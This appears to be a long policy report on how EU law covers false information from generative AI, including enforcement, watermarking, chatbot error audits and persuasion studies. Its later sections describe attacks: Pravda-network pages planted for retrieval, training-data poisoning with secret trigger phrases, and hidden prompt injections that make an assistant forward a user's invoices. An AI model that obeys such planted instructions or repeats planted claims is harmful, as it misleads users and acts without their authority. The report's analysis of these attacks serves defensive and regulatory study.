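Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok were among the signatories when the code gained its new status. Twitter, now X, had left in May 2023. Signatories can also drop individual commitments without leaving the code. In January 2025 Google told the Commission that it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube videos and would withdraw from the code's fact-checking commitments.

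The change of status gave the code somewhat more force. Auditors now check whether very large services keep their commitments, and the DSA's recitals allow the Commission to consider an unexplained refusal to take part when deciding whether a company has broken the law. But joining remains voluntary, so Novelli and colleagues' complaint about the earlier version still largely applies.

The code also suits social networks better than chatbots. On a social network, a fact-checker can find a popular false post and the platform can attach a correction for later readers. This doesn't work for a chatbot's answer, because only the person who asked sees it.

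Companies also write their own reports under the code. In April 2025, TikTok reported that it had removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians during 2024, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). Nobody can tell from this figure how well TikTok's measures worked without knowing how many networks it missed.

### What enforcement has achieved

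The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was not for misinformation. Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*, a note from a law firm, lists three breaches:

- X sold blue checkmarks that looked like proof of identity, although it did not verify the buyers;
- its public archive of advertisements was not transparent enough;
- it gave researchers too little access to public data.

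None of these findings required the Commission to decide whether a post was true. They still matter for misinformation because false checkmarks help impostors and because outsiders need data to study campaigns. *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the faults in the archive prevented researchers and civil society groups from properly examining potential threats.

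The Commission's original investigation of X, opened in December 2023, also covered the spread of illegal content and X's measures against information manipulation. According to its November 2026 list, the Commission has not reached a decision on X's handling of manipulation. The Commission accepted an action plan from X in July 2026, and X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the fine.

In September, the US Justice Department applied to support X in that case. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that US officials have criticised the DSA as censorship, though the department's own statement accused the Commission of overreaching its jurisdiction. The censorship criticism fits this fine poorly, but it would be more serious if the Commission later punished X for leaving lawful posts online.

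Temu's €200 million fine in May 2026 is a better guide to what the Commission may expect of OpenAI. According to Loyens & Loeff, the online marketplace had based its risk assessment on general information about its industry and underestimated how often customers would find illegal products. Test purchases then turned up many unsafe chargers and baby toys. The Commission could similarly test ChatGPT by asking it hundreds of questions about an election. If OpenAI had relied on general research about language models and never tested ChatGPT in Latvian, its risk assessment would have a similar weakness.

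The comparison is limited because a wrong deadline, unlike a dangerous toy, is usually legal. The same limit applies to the €550 million fine that July on another marketplace, AliExpress, because the Commission's earlier findings in that case concerned illegal products.

The Commission has gone further with lawful content in two cases against TikTok, though neither concerns falsehood. In February 2026, it provisionally found that features such as infinite scrolling made the app addictive. In November, it objected to TikTok's feed repeatedly showing people videos about sadness or body image once they had watched similar ones, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*. The objection is to the system that keeps supplying these videos, since a single one may be harmless. If these findings stand, the Commission could make a similar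 argument about a chatbot that increasingly agrees with a user's false belief during a conversation.

The TikTok case over Romania's presidential election shows how slow the process can be. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round in December 2024, after the authorities reported large disinformation campaigns and the use of bots on TikTok. The Commission opened proceedings against the company that month. In October 2026 it was still requesting evidence from TikTok, DailyBusiness.ro reported. A spokesman said the Commission wanted only to make sure that the result reflected the voters' choice, not to decide who should win.

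By early November 2026, the Commission had fined three companies under the DSA, none of them for lawful misinformation. It has so far penalised breaches of the risk duties mainly where illegality gave it a clear standard. Supervising OpenAI under these duties will be harder because much of the harm may come from lawful answers.

### Marking AI content under the AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act addresses a different problem, which is that people may not know a machine produced what they see or hear. It divides the obligations between the providers of AI systems and the organisations that use them.

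| Who has the duty | What Article 50 requires | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a chatbot | Make sure that users know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
| Provider of a system that generates text, images, audio or video | Mark the output so that software can detect its origin | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for those already on the market |
| Organisation that publishes a deepfake | Disclose that the content is artificial, with lighter rules for art and satire | 2 August 2026 |
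| Organisation that publishes AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. People who use AI privately do not have to disclose it, so someone who posts a fake recording of a mayor as a prank may not breach Article 50.

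The European Commission describes a code of practice as the way to put these rules into practice. The first draft, from December 2025, proposed combining hidden watermarks with file metadata because no single technique is reliable enough. It also proposed free tools for detecting marked content and a common icon for deepfakes. The code is voluntary, like the AI Act's code for general-purpose models.

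One way to watermark text is to adjust the model's choice of words. Before each token, a secret key divides the vocabulary in half, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text of 200 tokens would contain about 100 from the favoured halves, with a standard deviation of √(200 × ½ × ½), or about 7. A text with 140 is more than five standard deviations above that, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. If someone rewrites the text, the number falls back towards 100 and the watermark may disappear.

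The watermark depends on which words the model chose, not on whether they are true. ChatGPT's answer to Aoife would carry the same mark whether the deadline it gave was right or wrong. She already knew that she was talking to a chatbot. The label may make her more cautious, but it does not help her work out which of the chatbot's answers to doubt.

Marks are more useful after content leaves the chatbot. If a social network can detect that a video of an explosion came from an AI system, it can label the video under its DSA duties before people share it as news. The AI Act's recitals link marking to those duties. However, an honest campaign video may get the same label, and some viewers may wrongly assume that unlabelled videos are genuine.

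### Extending removal duties to lawful misinformation

Novelli and colleagues propose requiring platforms to remove lawful misinformation, to address cases like Aoife's. But a removal duty has problems that the duty to manage risks mostly avoids.

#### Who decides what is false

Under the present rules, parliaments define illegal content and courts make the final decision on what meets the definition. A duty to remove misinformation would require someone to decide what is false, often quickly and before the facts are settled. In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that the COVID-19 virus was man-made. It stopped that May, after investigators and scientists had begun to take the possibility of a laboratory origin more seriously. Under a legal duty, the company might have had to keep removing the claims until an authority reversed its position.

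Governments could also misuse the power. In 2020, Hungary made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to spread falsehoods that obstructed its pandemic response. If an EU removal duty relied on national authorities to identify misinformation, a government could use it to suppress criticism across many services at once.

A narrow law applied by a judge can avoid some of these problems. Since 2018, French courts have been able to order an end to the spread of false claims in the three months before a national election. The claims must be likely to distort the vote, and someone must be spreading them deliberately, on a large scale and by artificial or automated means. A judge has 48 hours to rule. In 2019, two politicians tried to use the law against a tweet in which the interior minister said that protesters had attacked a Paris hospital. The court refused, partly because the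 minister had exaggerated a real event.

That case was simpler than many political disputes, because video showed people entering the hospital grounds. A court still had to decide whether "attacked" was false or merely exaggerated. A chatbot's provider would have to make huge numbers of such judgements.

#### Freedom of expression

A removal duty would limit the freedom of expression that Article 11 of the Charter protects, so it would need a legal basis and a legitimate aim, and it would have to be proportionate. False statements do not automatically lose this protection. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Ukraine had violated a man's freedom of expression by convicting him for distributing a forged newspaper article that claimed a presidential candidate was dead. The court held that this freedom covers discussing information even when people strongly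 suspect it is untrue. The Charter must give at least the same protection.

The term "misinformation" is also hard to apply. It can cover an honest mistake, an outdated scientific finding, a joke or a misleading selection of true facts. People need to be able to foresee what a law forbids, which would be hard under a ban on "harmful misinformation". A ban would also have to be proportionate, so legislators would have to explain why less intrusive measures, such as links to official sources, were not enough.

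The EU can still restrict propaganda in some cases. In 2022, the General Court upheld the EU's temporary ban on broadcasts by the Russian state channel RT, given the war in Ukraine and RT's support for it. But the Council of the EU had adopted that ban through a legal act against a named broadcaster, and a permanent duty covering everyone's false statements would be far broader.

#### Removing too much

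The threat of fines would encourage companies to remove too much, and automated filters would make this worse, even if they were fairly accurate.

Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers about an election, of which 20,000 are false. A filter that blocks 90% of the false answers and 5% of the true ones would block 18,000 false answers and 49,000 true ones. About 73% of the blocked answers would be true, because the chatbot gives far more true answers than false ones. If the chatbot made fewer errors, true answers would make up an even larger share of what the same filter blocked.

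In a 2022 copyright judgment, the Court of Justice held that a filter that could not adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads would be incompatible with freedom of expression. Lawful misinformation would be harder for a filter to identify than copyright infringement, because a copyright filter can compare an upload with a known work.

#### An answer with nothing to remove

Removal was designed for services that store posts. A notice under the DSA must identify the exact location of the content, usually with a web address, so that the service can delete it. The answer Aoife received exists only in her conversation. Deleting it after she has read it would not help her, and the next voter might get the same wrong date in different words.

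A provider would have to find such false answers before removing them, which could mean searching millions of private conversations for political statements. That would be hard to reconcile with the DSA's ban on general monitoring and would worry many users more than the false answers do. A removal duty makes more sense for content that users publish, such as a public custom GPT whose instructions contain a false deadline.

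#### The best reply

Supporters of revision can answer many of these objections by proposing a duty to prevent and correct errors instead of removal. If OpenAI learned that ChatGPT was giving Irish voters the wrong deadline, it would have to fix the answer for everyone who asked afterwards. No user would lose a post, and nobody would have to read private conversations. Novelli and colleagues already combine their removal proposal with rules on how developers design models, so this change would not be a large one for them.

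Supporters of a duty to be accurate can also argue that the free-speech objection is weaker for chatbots than for social networks. When a platform deletes a post, it silences the person who wrote it. A chatbot's answer has no comparable human author, and the provider already shapes it through training and hidden instructions. The user has the clearest interest, because users have a right to receive information, but they gain little from being given a wrong date. On this view, a duty to be accurate is closer to a product quality standard than to censorship.

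The argument is convincing for facts that an official source can settle. It is less convincing for disputed facts, because users also have an interest in hearing answers that the authorities dislike, and a government that could correct a chatbot used by millions would have great influence over public debate. EU law has also tended not to treat wrong information as a faulty product. In 2021, the Court of Justice ruled that a newspaper was not a defective product after its health column mistakenly advised a reader to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours instead of minutes.

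A narrow correction duty would therefore be much easier to defend than the removal duty Novelli and colleagues propose. It could cover facts such as voting dates and polling places, and apply once the provider knew of the error. The Commission can probably already demand most of this for ChatGPT's search function under Article 35. The new duty would matter more for smaller chatbots and for Aoife, who could insist on a correction without first proving that the provider's whole system was inadequate.

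## How much false information generative AI produces, and how it is planted

Whether either law needs revising depends partly on how much harm false answers do. How often an assistant is wrong does not determine how much it sways voters, so errors and influence need separate evidence. Researchers have also tested whether outsiders can plant falsehoods in a chatbot's answers, which would be both a security problem and a misinformation problem.

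### How often assistants give false answers

Published error rates range from about 5% to 45%, mostly because researchers ask different questions and count different things as errors.

In July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and keeps a database of false claims, tested six chatbots. They chose 15 falsehoods that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had recently spread, and asked two questions about each. One was neutral and the other assumed the falsehood was true. For example, one question asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six chatbots rejected that premise. Across all the questions, they debunked the falsehood about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

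NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which few studies do. It counted a search as a failure if the only relevant links on the first page repeated the falsehood, and a chatbot's answer as a failure if it didn't challenge the falsehood at all. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the falsehoods, while Bing's debunked fewer than half. Someone who checks a rumour with a chatbot may therefore be better informed than someone who searches for it. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions and that many of the answers counted as failures contained useful context.

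NewsGuard's regular audits have found higher error rates. In January 2026, 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026). *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported a rate of 35% in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

Part of that rise came from chatbots answering questions they used to refuse. They declined 31% of NewsGuard's questions in August 2024 and none a year later, according to the company's summary in beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, so about 26% of the answers they gave in 2024 were false (18 ÷ 69). The share of answers that were false rose by about a third, but users saw nearly twice as many falsehoods because the earlier refusals hadn't misled anyone.

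These audits are stress tests. NewsGuard picks claims it already knows are false, and a third of its prompts imitate someone trying to produce propaganda. Its averages therefore can't show how often an ordinary user gets a false answer. NewsGuard also sells data about unreliable sources, so it benefits when AI companies worry about them.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, comes closer to ordinary use. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages and assessed more than 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers.

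Many of those answers were not false. The most common problem was sourcing, which affected 31% of answers, for instance when an assistant attributed a claim to a broadcaster that had never made it. About a fifth had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated facts. The accuracy figure is more relevant to misinformation, although a false attribution can also mislead people by making a claim seem to come from a source they trust.

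Results also varied widely between products. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, while the other three assistants averaged about 17%, assuming each gave the same number of answers. A regulator that relied on the overall figure would overestimate the problem for the other three companies and badly underestimate it for Google.

The share of assistants' answers about BBC news with significant problems fell from 51% in the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the EBU's, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The EBU doesn't appear to have repeated the study. It was still citing the 2025 results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), so those results describe products that companies have since replaced. The same article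 cites a Reuters Institute survey that found 10% of people use chatbots for news.

The broadcasters had an interest in the result because chatbots compete with them for readers. But their main demand is that regulators enforce the existing laws on digital services, media pluralism and information integrity (EBU, 2025), which supports enforcement more than revision.

Errors about elections have received less study. *Electoral Hallucinations* (2026), by the British think tank Demos, tested five services on one day before the 2026 Scottish election and judged them unreliable. A single day is a small sample for products that change often, but OpenAI will have to consider this kind of test for ChatGPT under the DSA.

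### Whether AI-made content changes minds or votes

A short conversation with a chatbot can change people's political opinions considerably when researchers arrange it, but the effect is much smaller when the chatbot discusses politics only if the user brings it up.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. In one, the chatbot argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without revealing its purpose. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them also had a single openly persuasive conversation afterwards.

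Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question. The one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Hidden persuasion probably had less effect because people seldom talk about economic policy with a chatbot, so there were few chances to persuade them. For the DSA, this suggests that a slight bias in everyday answers is less dangerous than a campaign that gets voters to discuss politics with a chatbot at length. However, the experiment covered only one policy, and other subjects may come up more often.

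*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI had sizeable effects on whether people signed real petitions. This weakens the objection that these experiments measure only changes in questionnaire answers, which don't always lead to action.

The largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also examined accuracy. In them, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10 points on a 100-point scale, 41% more than a 200-word text by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained.

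Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear, added less than one point. Asking the model to provide facts and evidence raised the average effect more, from 8.3 to 10.6 points. With that instruction, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than ten under other instructions.

Researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This may be because models make more mistakes when pushed to supply more facts, so the finding doesn't prove that false claims persuade better than true ones. Even if accuracy had stayed at 80%, a conversation with 25 claims would contain five false ones, compared with two in a conversation with ten. A campaign that trained a chatbot only to persuade could therefore spread misinformation unintentionally.

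*Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports one such experiment, in which 2,118 Poles talked to a chatbot that supported one of the candidates before their country's 2025 presidential election. The chatbot moved supporters of the other side by about 10 percentage points, compared with about 4 points or less in a similar American experiment before the 2024 election. In both countries, models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

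Sceptics accept these results but doubt they apply to whole elections, because most voters never have such a conversation. If 1% of voters had one as effective as Velez's open conversation, opinion across the electorate would shift by about a fifth of a percentage point. That could decide a very close vote, but only if the other side did nothing similar. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that attention is limited outside a study, although their participants could leave early and stayed nine minutes on average.

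Studies of fakes in elections have found little visible effect. Sam Stockwell (2024), of the Alan Turing Institute, counted 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in that year's British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. He found no evidence that they had changed the results. In October 2025, days before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news bulletin showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race, but she won by a wide margin.

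These cases are only weakly reassuring. An effect too small to change a landslide could still matter in a close race, and fakes have become cheaper to make and more realistic since 2024. Counting viral fakes also misses private conversations with chatbots, which nobody outside the companies can observe. The evidence justifies requiring large services to measure the risk, but it doesn't show that AI has changed the outcome of a European election.

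### How outsiders plant a falsehood

A chatbot can pick up a planted falsehood from its training data or from a web search. Search is the faster route. When someone asks about a recent event, the chatbot searches the web, adds passages from the results to the user's question and writes an answer based on the combined text. An outsider who gets a false page into those results can influence the answer within hours, without access to the company's systems.

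Planting false information through training data takes months, because the developer has to collect the page, keep it after filtering, and train a new model on it. Poisoning experiments have shown that a few hundred documents can teach a model to react to a secret phrase. That result may not extend to false claims about well-known events, because the secret phrase appears almost nowhere else in the training data, while thousands of accurate articles contradict the false claim.

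The Pravda network is the best-known suspected attempt to use both routes. Its sites look like local news outlets but mostly republish and translate material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed aimed at chatbots more than human readers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard counts nearly 300 active sites, which published 6.3 million articles in 2025 and repeated 115 false claims.

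Publishing many copies of a false claim in many languages makes it more likely that one will match a user's question, and a model may wrongly treat the copies as independent confirmation. Search engines also tend to rank a page higher when other sites link to it. Marc Faddoul of the research group AI Forensics told NewsGuard that news reports exposing the network could raise its sites' rankings by linking to them.

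Estimates of how well this works differ widely. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) made the original claim for NewsGuard. *LLMs grooming or data voids* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested it a month later. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025), an Institute for Strategic Dialogue investigation, looked at Russian sources more generally. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports on a newer study by Demos.

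| Study | What the researchers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demos, July 2026, in Nilsson-Julien | 50 claims from a sanctioned fake human rights group, five models | 16.6% of answers endorsed the claims or treated the group's material as a legitimate part of the debate |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 15 questions about the war in Ukraine in five languages, four chatbots, 300 answers | 18% cited sources linked to the Russian state, but only two links led to Pravda |
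| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, four chatbots, 416 answers | 5% supported the falsehood and 8% cited Pravda |
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 15 false claims, three styles of prompt, ten chatbots, 450 answers | 33% repeated the falsehood |

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and for mixing up falsehoods that chatbots repeated with ones they flagged. The last criticism seems only partly right. According to The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots*, NewsGuard also reported that chatbots debunked the claims 48.2% of the time and gave inconclusive answers 18.2% of the time.

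The choice of questions explains much of the difference. When Alyukov and colleagues asked about widely reported subjects, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, no chatbot cited Pravda. All 34 answers that cited Pravda were responses to NewsGuard's questions or to very specific ones, such as whether the Pentagon supervised 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia. Only four of those answers used a Pravda link to support a falsehood.

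They attribute this pattern to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little. A chatbot that searches for 13 laboratories in Armenia may find only the sites that invented them. If this explanation is right, the main problem is a shortage of good information, and the remedy is more reporting and fact-checking. Commenting on similar findings, Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, and that fact-checks in the training data may help greatly.

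In the same study, Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood but never cited Pravda, so most of the false answers came from a chatbot with no visible connection to the network. Gemini might have learned the claims in training, found them elsewhere or guessed wrong. Copilot cited Pravda 28 times but rarely repeated the falsehood. The paper also acknowledges that the study is small and covers only English.

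Data voids and deliberate planting can occur together. A newly invented story starts in a data void because no newspaper has written about it yet, and whoever invents it can fill that void before fact-checkers respond. For this reason, Riddle, a website that analyses Russian politics, argues that the academic findings don't contradict NewsGuard's. The academic evidence shows that flooding the web doesn't work on every subject, but it doesn't rule out that flooding works for a while on new and obscure ones.

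The Demos study supports this view. Its researchers asked AI models about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which the late Wagner Group leader Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and which poses as a human rights organisation. One claim was that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products. About 52% of the answers rejected or debunked the claims in some way, but another 30.9% discussed the subject without mentioning that a source was under sanctions. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used a retired model that was available only to developers, and Mistral similarly distinguished between a raw model and its finished product. Both objections are reasonable if the question is what consumers see, but many companies build their own apps on raw models.

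The wording of a question also matters. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's test, 11% of answers to neutral questions cited sources linked to the Russian state, compared with 24% when the user demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. Results differed little between the five western European languages tested. But a January 2026 study by Policy Genome found that the language of a question affected how likely an answer was to contain propaganda, according to Euronews (2026). Policy Genome asked Western, Chinese and Russian chatbots seven questions, including whether the Bucha massacre was staged.

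Little is known about how many people see such answers. An Insight News Media investigation, described in Espreso's *AI chatbots quietly driving hundreds of thousands of users to Kremlin propaganda* (2026), found that chatbots sent at least 300,000 visits to eight Kremlin-linked sites in the last quarter of 2025. That is about 100,000 visits a month from several chatbots, while ChatGPT's search function alone has 159 million monthly users in the EU. But visits understate exposure, because most people who read an answer don't click on its links.

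#### Keeping planted pages out

Some developers already filter their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a language model whose developers excluded websites under EU sanctions, among which they count the Pravda network. They took special care with Russian-language text because most of it comes from Russia, where the state controls what people can publish.

In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained coders to read 2,183 search results in nine languages and mark those that supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A blocklist of propaganda outlets is easy to apply, but it missed most of the marked results because the same narratives also appeared on mainstream sites. To catch the rest, developers would have to judge the content of each page, which again raises the question of who decides what is false.

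### One planted falsehood under three laws

In 2026, a video with the logo of the French magazine *Le Point* claimed that 20,000 Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France were staying there illegally. *Le Point* had not reported this. A French-language Pravda site published the claim as news. According to *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), Anthropic's chatbot Claude confirmed the claim and cited the Pravda site when NewsGuard asked it a question in April that assumed the claim was true. In July, Meta AI also attributed the claim to *Le Point*, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph of its answer that it could find no official confirmation.

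NewsGuard presented Claude's answer about *Le Point* as part of a sharp decline. Claude had repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in three of 20 answers to typical users' questions, citing Russian state-affiliated media each time. In seven earlier audits, it had cited such media in only 4% of answers. However, three failures in 20 answers are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 38%. The *Le Point* answer shows that Claude can repeat a planted claim, but the audit is too small to show how often that happens or whether it has become more common.

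#### Is it a vulnerability under the CRA?

Claude and Meta AI are available as phone apps, so the CRA probably covers the models behind them. The operators of the Pravda site published a false article, and the chatbot retrieved it without anyone breaking into either company's systems.

This could still reasonably count as a vulnerability. The CRA's definition of a vulnerability includes any "susceptibility" that a cyber threat can exploit, and such threats can include those that harm users. The CRA also defines security incidents by their effect on a product's ability to protect the integrity of "data or functions". Answering questions is the app's main function, and an outsider has interfered with it.

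But in computer security, integrity means that nobody has changed data or commands without permission, not that the data are true. The Pravda article reached Claude exactly as its publisher wrote it. Similarly, a web browser doesn't have a vulnerability just because it correctly displays a false article.

Annex I of the Cyber Resilience Act covers prompt injections much more clearly than false articles, because it protects commands and data against unauthorised manipulation. An injection gives an AI assistant an order that its user never authorised, such as forwarding her invoices. With a false article, the assistant still does what she asked but uses bad material. The lack of a break-in isn't enough to distinguish the two, because an injection can also arrive on an ordinary web page.

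Some pages both contain false information and give AI models hidden instructions. If the Pravda site had hidden a line telling AI models to treat it as an official French source, the false answer would have resulted from an unauthorised instruction, and the CRA should apply even though the only damage was a wrong answer. Demos told Nilsson-Julien that "the Russians" had surrounded the Foundation to Battle Injustice's documents with hundreds of small technical details that made them more visible to AI. Such details would amount to manipulation under the CRA if they instruct the model, but not if they only make a site look respectable.

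A broader reading would have awkward results. Because reporting duties already apply, a company might have to warn the authorities within 24 hours whenever it learned that its chatbot had repeated a planted story, and national cybersecurity teams would then have to decide whether claims about a war were true.

#### Is it a systemic risk under the DSA?

The DSA fits the event better because it doesn't require a breach or a technical flaw. Under Article 34, very large services must consider how "intentional manipulation" of their service, including by automated means, affects systemic risks. A network that publishes millions of articles to influence search results and chatbots is a plausible example of such manipulation, and false stories about refugees and soldiers can affect civic discourse.

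If the company's tests showed many false answers on new and obscure subjects, it would have to consider the risk whether the cause was an attack or a data void, and it wouldn't have to prove that the Kremlin intended to influence chatbots. It could then mitigate the risk by, for example, checking *Le Point*'s own website before attributing a story to it, or stating any doubts at the top of an answer.

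This duty depends on the service, however. The Commission has designated Facebook and Instagram, so Meta's risk assessment should cover its assistant where it is offered inside them. Claude is a standalone chatbot without a designation, so Anthropic has no such duty, even though both chatbots repeated the same story.

Sanctions law may offer a way to act without judging whether content is true. The EU has banned the broadcasting of several Russian state outlets, including RT, which Claude cited for another false answer in the same audit. If the ban covers chatbots that summarise or link to RT, the material could be illegal content under the DSA whether or not a particular article is accurate. This matters for articles like the one Claude cited, which correctly reported 45 deaths on a border river but also gave a false figure for Ukrainian military losses. Maristany de las Casas asks the Commission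 to clarify how sanctions apply to chatbot answers.

#### Is it poisoning under the AI Act?

Researchers often use "data poisoning" for any planted material, and Alyukov and colleagues apply it to attempts to influence chatbots through mass publication. Article 15 of the AI Act uses the term more narrowly, for attacks that try to manipulate the training data set. A page found through a live search isn't part of that set. It might instead count as an input designed to make the model err, if someone could show that its publisher designed it for that purpose.

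Even material that did enter the training data would be hard to classify. The Pravda network published articles that developers' own software may have collected; it didn't tamper with anyone's data set. The law could treat this as an attack if the aim was to corrupt models, but the same articles may also be ordinary propaganda for human readers. Outsiders can rarely check what a model learned from. Providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content that lists the largest web domains they collected from. These summaries could show whether Pravda sites were among those domains, but for older models they may not appear until August 2027.

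Article 15 doesn't usually apply to a general chatbot. The code of practice for the most capable models mentions large-scale manipulation, which is closer to the persuasion experiments than to one false story about French hospitals.

The result would change if a migration authority used a model to help assess asylum applications. That is a high-risk use, so from December 2027 the provider would need measures against poisoned training data and deceptive inputs. If the system searched the web and treated a Ukrainian applicant with suspicion because of the story about *Le Point*, the planted falsehood would be both a security and an accuracy problem under the AI Act, whereas the same answer given to a reader in a chat app would be neither.

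## What could be changed, by which procedure, and with what effect

The European Commission can change how both laws apply to generative AI without asking Parliament and the Council to vote on a new text, but it can't widen their scope that way. Only Parliament and the Council can change the definitions that keep a website's chatbot out of the CRA and limit the DSA to intermediaries. National governments can do little alone, because Article 4 of the CRA stops them from blocking compliant products and the DSA leaves them little room to add duties for online services. They can set stricter requirements for what they buy, so a ministry could refuse any email assistant that sends messages without the user's approval.

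### The means of change

| Means | Legal basis | Usual time | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance on the CRA | CRA, Article 26 | Months | Not binding |
| Guidelines and codes of conduct under the DSA | DSA, Articles 35 and 45 | Weeks to years | Not binding |
| Harmonised standards | CRA, Article 27 | Years | Voluntary, but gives a presumption of conformity |
| Delegated act changing Annex III | CRA, Articles 7 and 61 | Two to four months for objections, then normally at least a year | Binding |
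| Amendment by Parliament and the Council | Ordinary legislative procedure | Seven months to several years | Binding |

Guidance is the quickest thing to change. The consultation on the CRA guidance closed on 31 March 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU Commission's new guidance to push Cybersecurity Resilience Act* (2026), and the Commission approved the text less than four months later. A later edition could explain how to count prompt injections when reporting them. Under the DSA, the Commission consulted on its election guidelines in February 2024 and published them the following month. It could use the same power to recommend how providers of designated chatbots should test the chatbots' answers in each language. The Commission is also preparing a protocol to help authorities coordinate during large-scale information manipulation, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments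 Under the Digital Services Act*.

Standards take longer but give manufacturers more certainty. The Commission has requested about 41 for the CRA. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, under a draft timetable from July 2026 the two core standards were due by 31 October, the product standards are due by the end of December, and the rest are due by 30 October 2027. Article 27 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver a standard that doesn't meet it, provided no suitable standard is expected soon. The Commission could therefore set out tests for hidden instructions without amending Annex I, but it would have to request a standard first.

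The Commission can change specific parts of the CRA by delegated act. Under Article 7, it may add a category to Annex III, define it, remove it or move it between the annex's two classes. The act takes effect only if neither Parliament nor the Council objects within two months, and either can extend that period by two more. Article 31 also lets the Commission add items to a product's technical file "to take account of technological developments". The Commission could probably use this power to make manufacturers of AI products record how they tested for prompt injection.

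The DSA gives the Commission less room to make changes. It may adjust the threshold of 45 million users only if the EU's population changes by at least 5% from its 2020 level, and so far the population has grown by 2.7 million, or about 0.6%. The Commission therefore can't lower the threshold to include smaller chatbots. It can adopt a delegated act on how to count users, which could settle whether OpenAI must count people who never trigger a web search.

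#### Reviews and full amendment

Both laws require reviews. Under Article 70 of the CRA, the Commission must report on the incident reporting platform by 11 September 2028 and on the whole Act by 11 December 2030, then every four years. Article 91 of the DSA requires a report on the law's effect on small and medium-sized companies by 18 February 2027 and a full evaluation by 17 November 2027.

The European Commission completed a narrower DSA review in November 2025 and wrote in its *Report on the application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025) that it did not intend to "reopen or reconsider" the law. It found that the existing definitions could keep up with new technology and that AI services could count as platforms or search engines. But it said generative AI might lead it to revisit this conclusion in the 2027 evaluation.

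The designation of ChatGPT nine months later fits the Commission's first finding. The next evaluation may come too early to test that finding properly, because OpenAI's duties begin only ten months before the deadline. The Commission will probably have seen the company's first risk assessment by then, but outside critics may not have.

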